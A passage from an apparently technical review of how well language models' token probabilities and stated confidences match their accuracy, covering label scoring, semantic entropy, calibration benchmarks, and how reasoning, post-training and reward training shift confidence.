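Raw likelihood favours the shorter "positive". Length normalisation favours the Dickens passage, because a model that has memorised the text assigns each next word a high probability. Dividing by the label's probability after an empty input, without normalising for length, favours the passage even more strongly, because small differences per token multiply. If every token of a label is 10% more probable after the actual review than after an empty input, a two-token label gains a factor of 1.2, while a 60-token label gains a factor of about 300.

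The same pattern appeared in the full tests, which used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false labels and counts every label equally. With five examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.2 with raw likelihoods, 54.7 with length normalisation, 15.4 with division alone and 63.5 with both corrections. The combined method also had the best average for the other four models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Its gains were largest when many of the labels did not appear in the prompt. Raw likelihood did better than the combined method on two tasks with only four or five labels, where the examples had already shown the model the labels.

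Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extended the 2021 method from first tokens to whole labels, so their poor result for division alone is not evidence against the method's original use. The result is more relevant to Holtzman and colleagues' score, which has the same form. On CommonsenseQA, dividing by the empty-input score cut Llama 3.1 8B's F1 from 55.7 to 34.7, whereas dividing by the neutral-prompt probability had raised GPT-3's accuracy. The choice of neutral text may matter a great deal, although the models and prompts also differ.

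Length normalisation alone calibrated the model's confidence almost as well as the combined method, with an expected calibration error of 0.135 against 0.133. Division alone had an error of 0.635. Adding division to length normalisation mostly improved which label the model chose.

### Free answers grouped by meaning

Most users ask questions without supplying a list. A program can build one by sampling several answers from the model, and then pool those that mean the same thing, as Nakkiran and colleagues did in their work on calibration theory. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned this into a measure called semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the pooled probabilities p(c) of the different meanings c:

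SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Pooling the first two gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy drops to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", there would have been nothing to pool and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94. Low entropy after pooling means that the model nearly always gives the same answer, even if the wording varies.

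Kuhn and colleagues use a smaller language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. They group two answers together if each follows from the other, given the question. On 300 pairs of answers that they labelled by hand, this method matched their labels 93% to 96% of the time.

With ten samples per question from a 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a given passage. Just counting the different meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On the trivia questions, the ten samples had 3.9 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

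*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of the method. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer. This is good evidence that phrasing hides information about correctness, because the two measures differ mainly in whether they pool wordings with the same meaning. The comparison doesn't show how much semantic entropy improves on the likelihood of a single answer, because that was not the baseline.

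Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version that ignores token probabilities and instead estimates each meaning's probability from its share of the samples. It worked about as well. The shares still reflect the model's probabilities, since a meaning with a probability of 0.9 should appear in about nine of ten samples. But this version works with models whose developers keep token probabilities private.

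The grouping can go wrong. Asked when a television service was launched, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The program counted these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also argues that the original measure lacks a proper theoretical foundation, and derives new estimators for it.

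A more serious weakness is that semantic entropy cannot detect an error the model repeats every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five samples all state the same wrong answer, so the entropy is zero, as it would be if all five were correct. Farquhar and colleagues had limited their claim to arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a related distinction between errors that disappear when someone rewords the question or changes the settings and errors that remain. It finds that measures based on meaning suit the first kind.

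Repeated errors may be common in newer models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) tested four models on seven sets of questions. Among questions with wrong or made-up answers, all samples fell into one group in 39% to 99% of cases, depending on the set. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62, while a score computed from token probabilities across the same samples reached 0.56 to 0.81. The token probabilities therefore often indicated errors that the grouped answers did not.

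These results are less damaging than they look. The sets had only 30 to 200 questions each, and Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a general similarity score instead of testing whether each follows from the other. Two summaries that differ in one figure can score as very similar. On the financial summaries, where the 99% occurred, a measure that kept the degrees of similarity had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-5.4, against 0.49 for the standard one, so the samples must have differed in ways that the grouping hid.

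The main practical drawback is the extra compute, since generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much as generating one answer. The answers must then be compared in up to 45 pairs, each in both directions, although Kuhn and colleagues found that this takes little compute because the comparing model is small. The sampling temperature also needs tuning. In their tests, 0.5 worked best because lower settings produced too little variety and higher ones too many errors. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) tries to reduce the compute needed by using a Bayesian estimate of the entropy.

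## Calibration tests: do likelihoods match accuracy on questions?

The best-known early calibration tests on question answering seem to contradict each other. One in 2020 found language models poorly calibrated, and one in 2022 found them well calibrated. The two tests used different models and different methods of turning token probabilities into confidence, and later tests suggest that both choices matter a great deal.

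### The first broad test

Jiang and colleagues used 16 question sets, covering subjects from school science to news. For multiple-choice questions, they listed the options in the prompt, computed the likelihood of each option's full text, and scaled these likelihoods to sum to 1. Their main model was UnifiedQA, a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 further trained on question answering. On one collection of multiple-choice sets, it answered 76.9% of the questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.095. On a harder collection of exam questions, its accuracy was 43.7% and its ECE was 0.222. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. An 11-billion-parameter version was better calibrated, with ECEs of 0.067 and 0.175 on the two collections.

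These figures cover every option, not just the one the model chose, which can make overconfidence look milder. Suppose a model always gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and its top option is right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.37 for the chosen options alone but 0.185 for all options, because three quarters of them are unchosen and have a gap of only 0.12 between confidence and accuracy. If the harder collection behaved like this example, an ECE of 0.222 would mean an error of about 0.44 on the chosen answers.

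Jiang and colleagues then tried several ways to improve calibration. They trained UnifiedQA to keep the log-probability of the right option well above those of the wrong ones, then applied temperature scaling, which divides all log-probabilities by a constant before renormalising. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident. They also tried summing the probabilities of paraphrases and adding a few sentences from Wikipedia to the question.

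| Version of UnifiedQA-3B | Accuracy, easier sets | ECE, easier sets | Accuracy, harder set | ECE, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9% | 0.095 | 43.7% | 0.222 |
| Retrained | 76.9% | 0.057 | 43.1% | 0.144 |
| Retrained, with temperature scaling | 76.9% | 0.049 | 43.1% | 0.075 |
| Retrained, with paraphrases | 76.7% | 0.051 | 42.9% | 0.122 |
| Retrained, with Wikipedia text | 74.4% | 0.051 | 43.2% | 0.130 |
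| All repairs together | 74.8% | 0.044 | 43.1% | 0.079 |

The full set of repairs cut the ECE on the easier sets by more than half, but also lowered accuracy by two points. On the harder set, temperature scaling alone did slightly better than the full set of repairs.

The small gain from paraphrases is surprising given the driving-exam example, in which changing "devoted" to "dedicated" raised a very low probability to a very high one. (The probabilities of the four wordings add up to 1.48, so they cannot be raw likelihoods. Presumably each is the wording's share of the total probability of that wording and the wrong options.) If such cases were common, adding up paraphrases should have helped more. However, the method used only five machine-made paraphrases per answer, which may have missed the wordings to which the model assigned higher probability.

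### Scoring a letter instead of an answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Their prompts listed the answer options, each labelled with a letter, and they used the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large public collection, and from four other question sets.

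The largest models were well calibrated. Calibration nearly always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included worked examples. It was good even on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions, although the theory gives little reason to expect good calibration there. The researchers saw no clear link between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-bench tasks, so the good results do not come only from easy questions.

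Neither the questions nor the way of computing the ECE can explain the disagreement with Jiang and colleagues. Both tests included the exam collection MMLU, on which UnifiedQA had an ECE of 0.222. Kadavath and colleagues counted only the most probable option, the method that gives the higher ECE when a model is overconfident.

The remaining differences are in the models and the question format. T5 learned to fill gaps in text, and UnifiedQA then had further training on correct answers. The Anthropic models had only learned to predict the next token, and were up to five times as large as the biggest UnifiedQA. Jiang and colleagues scored whole answers, which differ in length and have synonyms; scoring only an option's letter avoids both problems. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but format clearly has some effect, because the same Anthropic models were better calibrated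 with lettered options than with BIG-bench's default format.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration on letters, which had been good, got much worse. The 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, even after 20 examples. A model can therefore be good at comparing the listed answers without being able to tell whether any of them is right, which is the ability users need when they ask open questions.

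They also had the models judge one proposed answer at a time. The prompt asked whether the answer was true or false, and they used the probability the model gave to "true", which they call P(True), as its confidence. For answers taken from the tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. When it judged its own answers without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. Adding twenty examples improved the calibration considerably, but improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones much less.

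### Chat models rank answers better than they calibrate

Most people use post-trained models, and post-training can damage calibration. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice question sets with two versions of the prompt, for a total of about 600,000 prompts. As in the Anthropic study, they measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer letter.

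Most of the models were clearly overconfident. But for the ten most accurate models, the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, question set and prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 86.6% of the questions correctly, had an average AUROC of 0.855, where 0.5 is chance. Falcon 7B, which answered 29.1% correctly, had an average of 0.518.

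Across the 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), but calibration error was nearly unrelated to accuracy (−0.21). Plaut and colleagues conclude that better models will rank their answers better without becoming better calibrated. The first claim is well supported, although AUROC does not depend on accuracy alone. Mixtral was slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its AUROC was 0.62, against 0.76. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because a moderate correlation could easily go undetected with 14 models.

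The average AUROC also depended on the questions. It was 0.72 on a set of science questions but 0.58 on WinoGrande, which asks whom a pronoun refers to in a deliberately tricky sentence. The models' accuracy on WinoGrande was typical, so confidence scores can work poorly even on questions that aren't especially hard to answer.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Hamroun, 2025) compared the probability a model assigns to its answer letter with the confidence it states. Nine models answered 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, giving a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 for each. The typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, whether the answer was right or wrong. The letter's probability separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87 across models, compared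 with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. The gap was widest for Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.84 against 0.58.

GPT-4o had the best AUROC for both measures. About 72% of its answers had letter probabilities above the best cut-off, which rounds to 100%, and 98% of those were right, compared with 66% of the rest. The cut-off came from the same questions, so it would probably work a little less well on new ones. Token probabilities also kept their advantage in Chinese and French, but two small models had low AUROCs (0.56 and 0.59) on questions from mainland China.

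All nine models tended towards overconfidence. GPT-4o's calibration error was below 0.10, but the model was wrong on only 11% of the questions, so complete certainty about every answer would have given an error of just 0.11. Its Brier scores were 0.09 for token probabilities and 0.10 for stated confidence, and a constant confidence of 0.89 would also have scored 0.10. When a model is nearly always right, neither measure shows much about how well its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this, and it was clearly higher for token probabilities than for stated confidence.

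### Coins, dice and marbles

For most questions, nobody knows what probability a model should give, but games of chance are an exception. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts such as "Flip a coin", five times as written and five times with a cue such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Every reply was a possible outcome, but the probabilities were far from the correct ones.

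GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both answered "heads" all ten times, with an average probability above 0.99, and both always rolled a 4. With the word "fair" in the prompt, GPT-4.1 gave its roll a probability of 0.92 and DeepSeek gave its roll 0.59, while the correct value is 0.17. Adding "fair" often brought probabilities slightly closer to the correct values, but it sometimes moved them further away, as when DeepSeek's probability for the die rose from 0.3 to 0.59. Toney-Wails and Wails describe GPT-4.1's result for a random date as nearly perfect because its probability of 0.028 is close to the correct 0.0027 in absolute terms, but it is about ten times the correct value.

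*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* tested 12 models on about 200,000 problems of this kind, most of them made from templates about coloured marbles. In one example, the chance of drawing red from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones is 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%. Smaller models often ignored the numbers. GPT-4o mini tended to pick whichever colour came first in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B tended to pick the second.

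These tests are good evidence that a token's probability is not the model's estimate of how likely an event is, since both models in the smaller test could describe the correct distribution when asked. The tests are much weaker evidence about confidence in answers. As in Wagner and Abend's coin example, a model that makes its best guess should put nearly all its probability on "red". The tests also have no right and wrong answers to rank, so a model could fail all of them and still have a high AUROC on exam questions.

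### Long answers with reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can score either the whole response or only the final answer. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared the two methods using five open models and three sets of mathematics problems. ICML lists what seems to be the same study under the title *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*. The table gives the ECE for two of the models on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, and on GSMHard, a harder set.

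| Model and problems | Accuracy | Average over all tokens | Geometric mean over all tokens | Geometric mean over answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 93.8% | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 70.1% | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.298 |

Averaging over all tokens gave a lower ECE than averaging over the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. The final answer usually repeats the result of the reasoning before it, so the model assigns its tokens probabilities near 1 even when the reasoning is wrong. For Qwen3-4B, the ECE of the answer tokens is almost exactly the share of wrong answers, which means that practically every answer had a confidence of 1.

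Ma and colleagues conclude that small differences in probability add up to a useful signal over the course of the reasoning. They have some direct evidence, because the running average of Llama's token probabilities on GSM8K rose in responses that ended in a right answer and fell in those that ended in a wrong one. The low ECEs are less convincing, because an average token probability can look calibrated on one problem set by coincidence. Llama's average seems to have been around 0.8 on both easy and hard problems, which matches its accuracy on GSM8K but is far too high for GSMHard.

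On GSMHard, Monte Carlo dropout, which takes more computation, had the lowest ECE for all five models, between 0.03 and 0.19. This method switches off random parts of the network, repeats the calculation several times and measures how much the answer tokens' probabilities change. But Ma and colleagues tuned the dropout rate separately for each model and problem set, so the comparison with untuned scores is somewhat uneven.

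Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, tested up to 20 open models, mostly on science questions. The ECE of the option-letter probabilities was much higher on problems that require several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact. They also warn against relying on ECE. In one of their examples, confidence had no visible relation to correctness, yet the ECE was lower than in another example where confidence clearly rose with accuracy. When nearly all confidences are high, ECE mostly measures how often the model is wrong, as it does for Qwen3-4B above.

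For the second part they collected 685,000 long answers and compared four measures of confidence, none of them the plain likelihood of the answer. In most models, neither stated confidence nor P(True) was meaningfully related to correctness. The encouraging P(True) results of 2022, by contrast, came from base models with examples in the prompt. Another of the four measures, claim-conditioned probability, scores each token by the share of its likely alternatives that keep the same meaning, then multiplies the scores. It fell towards zero as answers got longer, just as a raw likelihood does.

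The only measure Müller and colleagues found reliable was how often the same final answer came up in ten attempts, and they judge its calibration mainly from plots. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, a similar measure was clearly miscalibrated for post-trained models that reasoned before answering, so "reliable" probably means much better than the alternatives rather than accurate to within a few percentage points.

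### The same answer after different prompts

The same answer can have different token probabilities after different prompts. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much this matters. They had five open chat models answer questions from four question sets, using a prompt that asked for a best guess and a probability. They kept each answer and its grade fixed, then computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities in several contexts. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

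| Confidence measure | Average value | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score after the question alone | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | not given here | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The two token scores have practically the same ECE, but the models were usually underconfident after the question alone and always overconfident after the original prompt. The original prompt improved the ranking of answers in all 20 cases. A researcher who scored answers after the question alone would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers much better than token probabilities do, while one who used the original prompt would conclude the reverse.

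Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction. Asking for only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence. A likely reason is that a chat model would normally answer a bare question with a full sentence, so it gives a short answer a low probability whether or not the answer is right. When the models answered with a letter, the context changed the difference in AUROC by only 0.043 on average and never reversed the comparison. Hamroun's result for medical questions is therefore probably not an artifact of the prompt.

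Stated confidence also depended on wording. When Kim and Kang had the models rate correct trivia answers, the models gave the standard name 0.114 more confidence than another accepted name for the same thing. That is about twice the average difference between a right answer and a plausible wrong one (0.056).

### Moving a calibration to new questions

Correcting the scale of a confidence score often takes few marked answers. Ma and colleagues fitted an increasing curve from confidence to accuracy (isotonic regression), and 50 marked answers improved calibration substantially. With the full calibration set, Llama's ECE on GSMHard fell from 0.62 to 0.06 when confidence was averaged over the answer tokens. But a low ECE after this correction does not make the score useful, because a constant score equal to the model's accuracy would also have a low ECE.

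The corrections also transfer poorly to new questions and models. Jiang and colleagues chose a temperature of 1.35 on one group of question sets and applied it to another, where the best value was 1.13. This changed the model from overconfident to underconfident on the new sets. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a curve fitted to Llama's answers on GSM8K lowered its ECE on GSMHard by 0.21, but a curve fitted on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.19, because it reduced confidences that were nearly right for the easier problems. Using Qwen's curve for Llama on GSM8K raised the ECE by 0.46.

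In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures of uncertainty on trivia, mathematics and programming. Measures of agreement between sampled answers did best overall, but how well a measure worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

A new prompt can change how answers rank by probability, whereas a badly chosen recalibration curve leaves that ranking largely intact. Anyone who changes the prompt of a system that relies on token probabilities therefore needs to recheck both the ranking and how closely the probabilities match accuracy, using graded answers to the kind of question the system will face.

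## Before-and-after comparisons: confidence rises on wrong answers too

To see how a change to a model or its prompt affects the model's confidence, researchers have to test it on the same questions before and after the change. The change might be a request for reasoning or another round of training. They compare accuracy with average confidence, ideally with separate averages for right and wrong answers. The table shows an invented example.

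| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Average confidence on right answers | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Average confidence on wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Average confidence on all answers | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Overconfidence | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Average confidence before the change is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.84, which is 0.14 above the accuracy of 0.70. Afterwards it is 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.95, which is 0.20 above the accuracy of 0.75. The model is right more often, but its confidence is further from its accuracy. The extra right answers explain little of the rise in confidence, because the average would have reached only 0.85 if confidence had stayed at 0.90 on right answers and 0.70 on wrong ones.

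A model's average confidence on its wrong answers can rise while the model stays calibrated. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, and training raises both numbers to 90%. Its confidence on wrong answers has risen by 20 points, yet it was calibrated before and after.

A larger rise on wrong answers than on right ones doesn't prove that the ranking got worse either, because confidence cannot exceed 1 and right answers usually start closer to that limit. In the table, right answers gained 0.07 and closed 70% of the distance to 1, while wrong answers gained 0.18 and closed 60%. A change of scale that keeps the answers in the same order could produce these numbers and would leave the AUROC unchanged.

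### Answering directly and answering after reasoning

*Multiple Choice Questions* compared two prompts on more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning before the letter. The study measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the chosen letter.

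All seven models became more accurate and more confident when they reasoned before answering. Confidence rose on both right and wrong answers, but more on the wrong ones. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for all questions and for the questions where a model chose the same option with both prompts.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoning |
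|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA3.2-11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Measured across all questions, the ECE rose for five of the seven models. It fell for the two OpenAI models even though their confidence rose, presumably because their accuracy rose more.

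The average confidence on wrong answers can rise after reasoning even if the model becomes no more confident in any individual mistake. Reasoning corrects some mistakes and introduces others, so the averages before and after cover different sets of questions, and the later set is probably harder. For example, if a model gives 20 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.5 and 20 with 0.8, the average is 0.65. If reasoning corrects all the answers at 0.5 and changes nothing else, the average rises to 0.80.

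The questions with unchanged answers avoid this problem, because accuracy is the same with both prompts and only confidence can change. On these questions the ECE rose for all seven models, though by only 0.02 for the two OpenAI models. Some extra confidence would have been reasonable, since agreement between the two methods is a sign that an answer is right, but confidence rose more than accuracy justified.

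This is good evidence that reasoning can raise confidence too far without changing the answer, but weaker evidence that the effect is worse for wrong answers. The ECE for this subset pools right and wrong answers, and the subset excludes every question where reasoning changed the answer.

The effect also depends on the subject. In history and moral disputes, reasoning hardly changed accuracy and often lowered it, but confidence on wrong answers still rose considerably.

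The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on the confidence score. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for Llama-3.1-70B on trivia questions. For a score based on perplexity, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.166 without reasoning, 0.160 with an ordinary chain of thought, and 0.106 and 0.137 with two other reasoning prompts. For a score based on the network's internal states, the ECE rose from 0.113 without reasoning to 0.181 with an ordinary chain of thought.

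### Whether the model's own argument is the cause

*Multiple Choice Questions* suggests that the answer letter becomes more probable because the model predicts it from its own argument as well as from the question. If the argument ends in favour of option c, then "c" is the obvious next token. The probability of an answer given only the question is an average over all the arguments the model might have written:

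p(c | question) = Σ p(argument | question) × p(c | question, argument)

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of writing an argument for c and a 40% chance of writing one for b, and it always gives the letter it argued for a probability of 0.99. The average probability of c is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. But a user who sees only one response sees a letter with a probability of 0.99. That probability no longer reflects the model's uncertainty about which argument to write, though sampling several responses would reveal it.

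The study examined this explanation only through two selected responses, and they don't fully fit it. One question asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrongly argued that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, is a symptom, then correctly chose it as the exception. Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly, even though its argument contradicted that answer. In the other response, the model made a coherent but mistaken argument and then chose a wrong letter with a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. The letter's probability may therefore keep some information about errors, but two examples can't show how much.

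*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested a related idea in a larger experiment. It showed six chat models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The proposed answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The experiment covered all four options of each MMLU question, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong.

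Every model was more confident when the answer appeared to be its own. The average difference in P(True), the probability of the word "true", was 0.158, ranging from 0.070 for Qwen3 30B to 0.312 for Gemma 3 4B. The average was 0.181 when the models stated a percentage and 0.268 when they chose from phrases such as "very low" and "very high". The answers were identical, so the difference can't come from harder questions or changed answers. However, the experiment did not vary the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a written argument has the same effect.

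Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a model's confidence before reasoning estimates a different quantity from its confidence afterwards. If a model solves a problem in six out of ten attempts, its ideal confidence beforehand is 0.6. After an attempt, it should be 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Confidence should therefore rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones. The researchers trained models to state both confidences, each with its own target. On one set of mathematics problems, this cut the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single confidence.

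### Base models and their post-trained versions

The best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots confidence against accuracy for the answer letters A to D on part of MMLU. The report describes the base model as highly calibrated and says that post-training reduced its calibration significantly. It does not separate the stages of post-training, so the plots can't show which stage caused the drop.

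To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the post-trained models first with the same plain prompt as the base models, then with the same questions in the chat format that assistants normally use. The table shows the ECE of the letter probabilities on MMLU and, for the chat format, the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Wrong answers, chat format |
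|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 percentage points to the ECE and the chat format another 2.7, while accuracy rose by 4.8 points in total. Most of the damage therefore came from the training. For both Gemma models and Qwen3 4B, the final ECE is close to the share of wrong answers, again a sign of near-certainty on almost every question. (The paper describes the ECE as covering all four options. Complete certainty would then give Gemma 3 4B only about 0.21, so the values seem to be for the chosen option alone.)

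Post-training, like reasoning, changes which questions a model gets wrong. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, therefore looked separately at questions on which the base and post-trained versions agree. They measured the probability of each answer option at every layer, or successive stage of the network's calculation. When Llama 3.1 8B and its post-trained version chose the same answer, their probabilities stayed similar through most of the layers, but the post-trained version ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, their probabilities diverged abruptly at a middle layer.

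Rescaling the models' confidence can correct much of this miscalibration. Luo and colleagues used the base model to choose a single temperature for each post-trained model, without any labelled answers. This cut the ECE from 10.8% to 2.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 16.7% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 23.8% to 5.2% for Gemma-3-27B.

Post-training may also damage the ranking of answers by confidence, which is harder to repair. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2. They sampled 12 answers to each question and measured how widely the answers varied in meaning. On trivia questions, this spread predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. On questions people had typed into Google, the figures were 0.778 and 0.681.

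The chat model was also more sensitive to the wording of the question. When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question, its AUROC rose to 0.836 and 0.731, while the base model's hardly changed. So about half of the gap came from the chat model's sensitivity to one particular wording. The confidence measure here is the variety of sampled answers, though, and a chat model's token probabilities might rank its answers better or worse.

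Training longer on human text does not seem to do the same harm. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) followed the Pythia models through their initial training. For next-token prediction, the ECE dropped early and then stayed low while accuracy kept improving. This supports the theoretical argument that calibration depends on the training objective. So does Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three related Mistral models, in which preference training worsened calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also attributes poor calibration to what developers measure. They optimise accuracy and seldom check calibration, so poor calibration goes uncorrected.

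### Rewarding right answers

Reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts math or coding problems, and a program checks each answer, typically giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely.

This reward favours certainty even when the model has good reason to be unsure. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. If it answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

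0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The best choice is q = 1, whereas log loss would be lowest at q = 0.6. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) similarly notes that such training encourages models to guess when unsure and can leave most of the probability on a single output.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B during this kind of training on mathematics. They tested it on AIME, a difficult US school competition, with eight attempts per problem. Confidence rose steadily from an average of about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Overconfidence, measured as the ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

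These confidences can't be likelihoods of whole solutions, which are close to zero for such long texts, so they must be either stated confidences or some kind of average over tokens. The result combines right and wrong answers, but wrong answers are not very rare on a competition this hard, so when nearly all confidences are above 0.95, wrong answers must have high ones too.

If a problem has several correct responses, a model earns the full reward however it divides its probability among them, so putting it all on one is optimal but not required. Ma, Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that, without a term that rewards variety, the best solution puts all its probability on one response, which is therefore too strong. Certainty is fine on problems the model always solves, but it becomes a fault when it carries over to problems the model can't solve.

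They also explain why simple remedies reduce accuracy. When a model is overconfident and its confidence is higher on right answers, the adjustment that most improves accuracy partly conflicts with the one that improves calibration. In their tests, two methods that mixed a calibration reward into ordinary training reduced overconfidence but solved fewer problems. Their own method has the model state its confidence after the solution, and rewards the solution and the stated confidence separately. This lowered Qwen3-8B's average ECE across five mathematics tests from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as ordinary reward training.

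The improvement in ECE may not help much with identifying errors. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, stated confidences cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share, even when the method trains calibration directly.

### How fine-tuning makes wrong answers more likely

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers with log loss, the same objective used in its initial training. It can still raise the likelihood of wrong answers along with right ones, because the two share many tokens.

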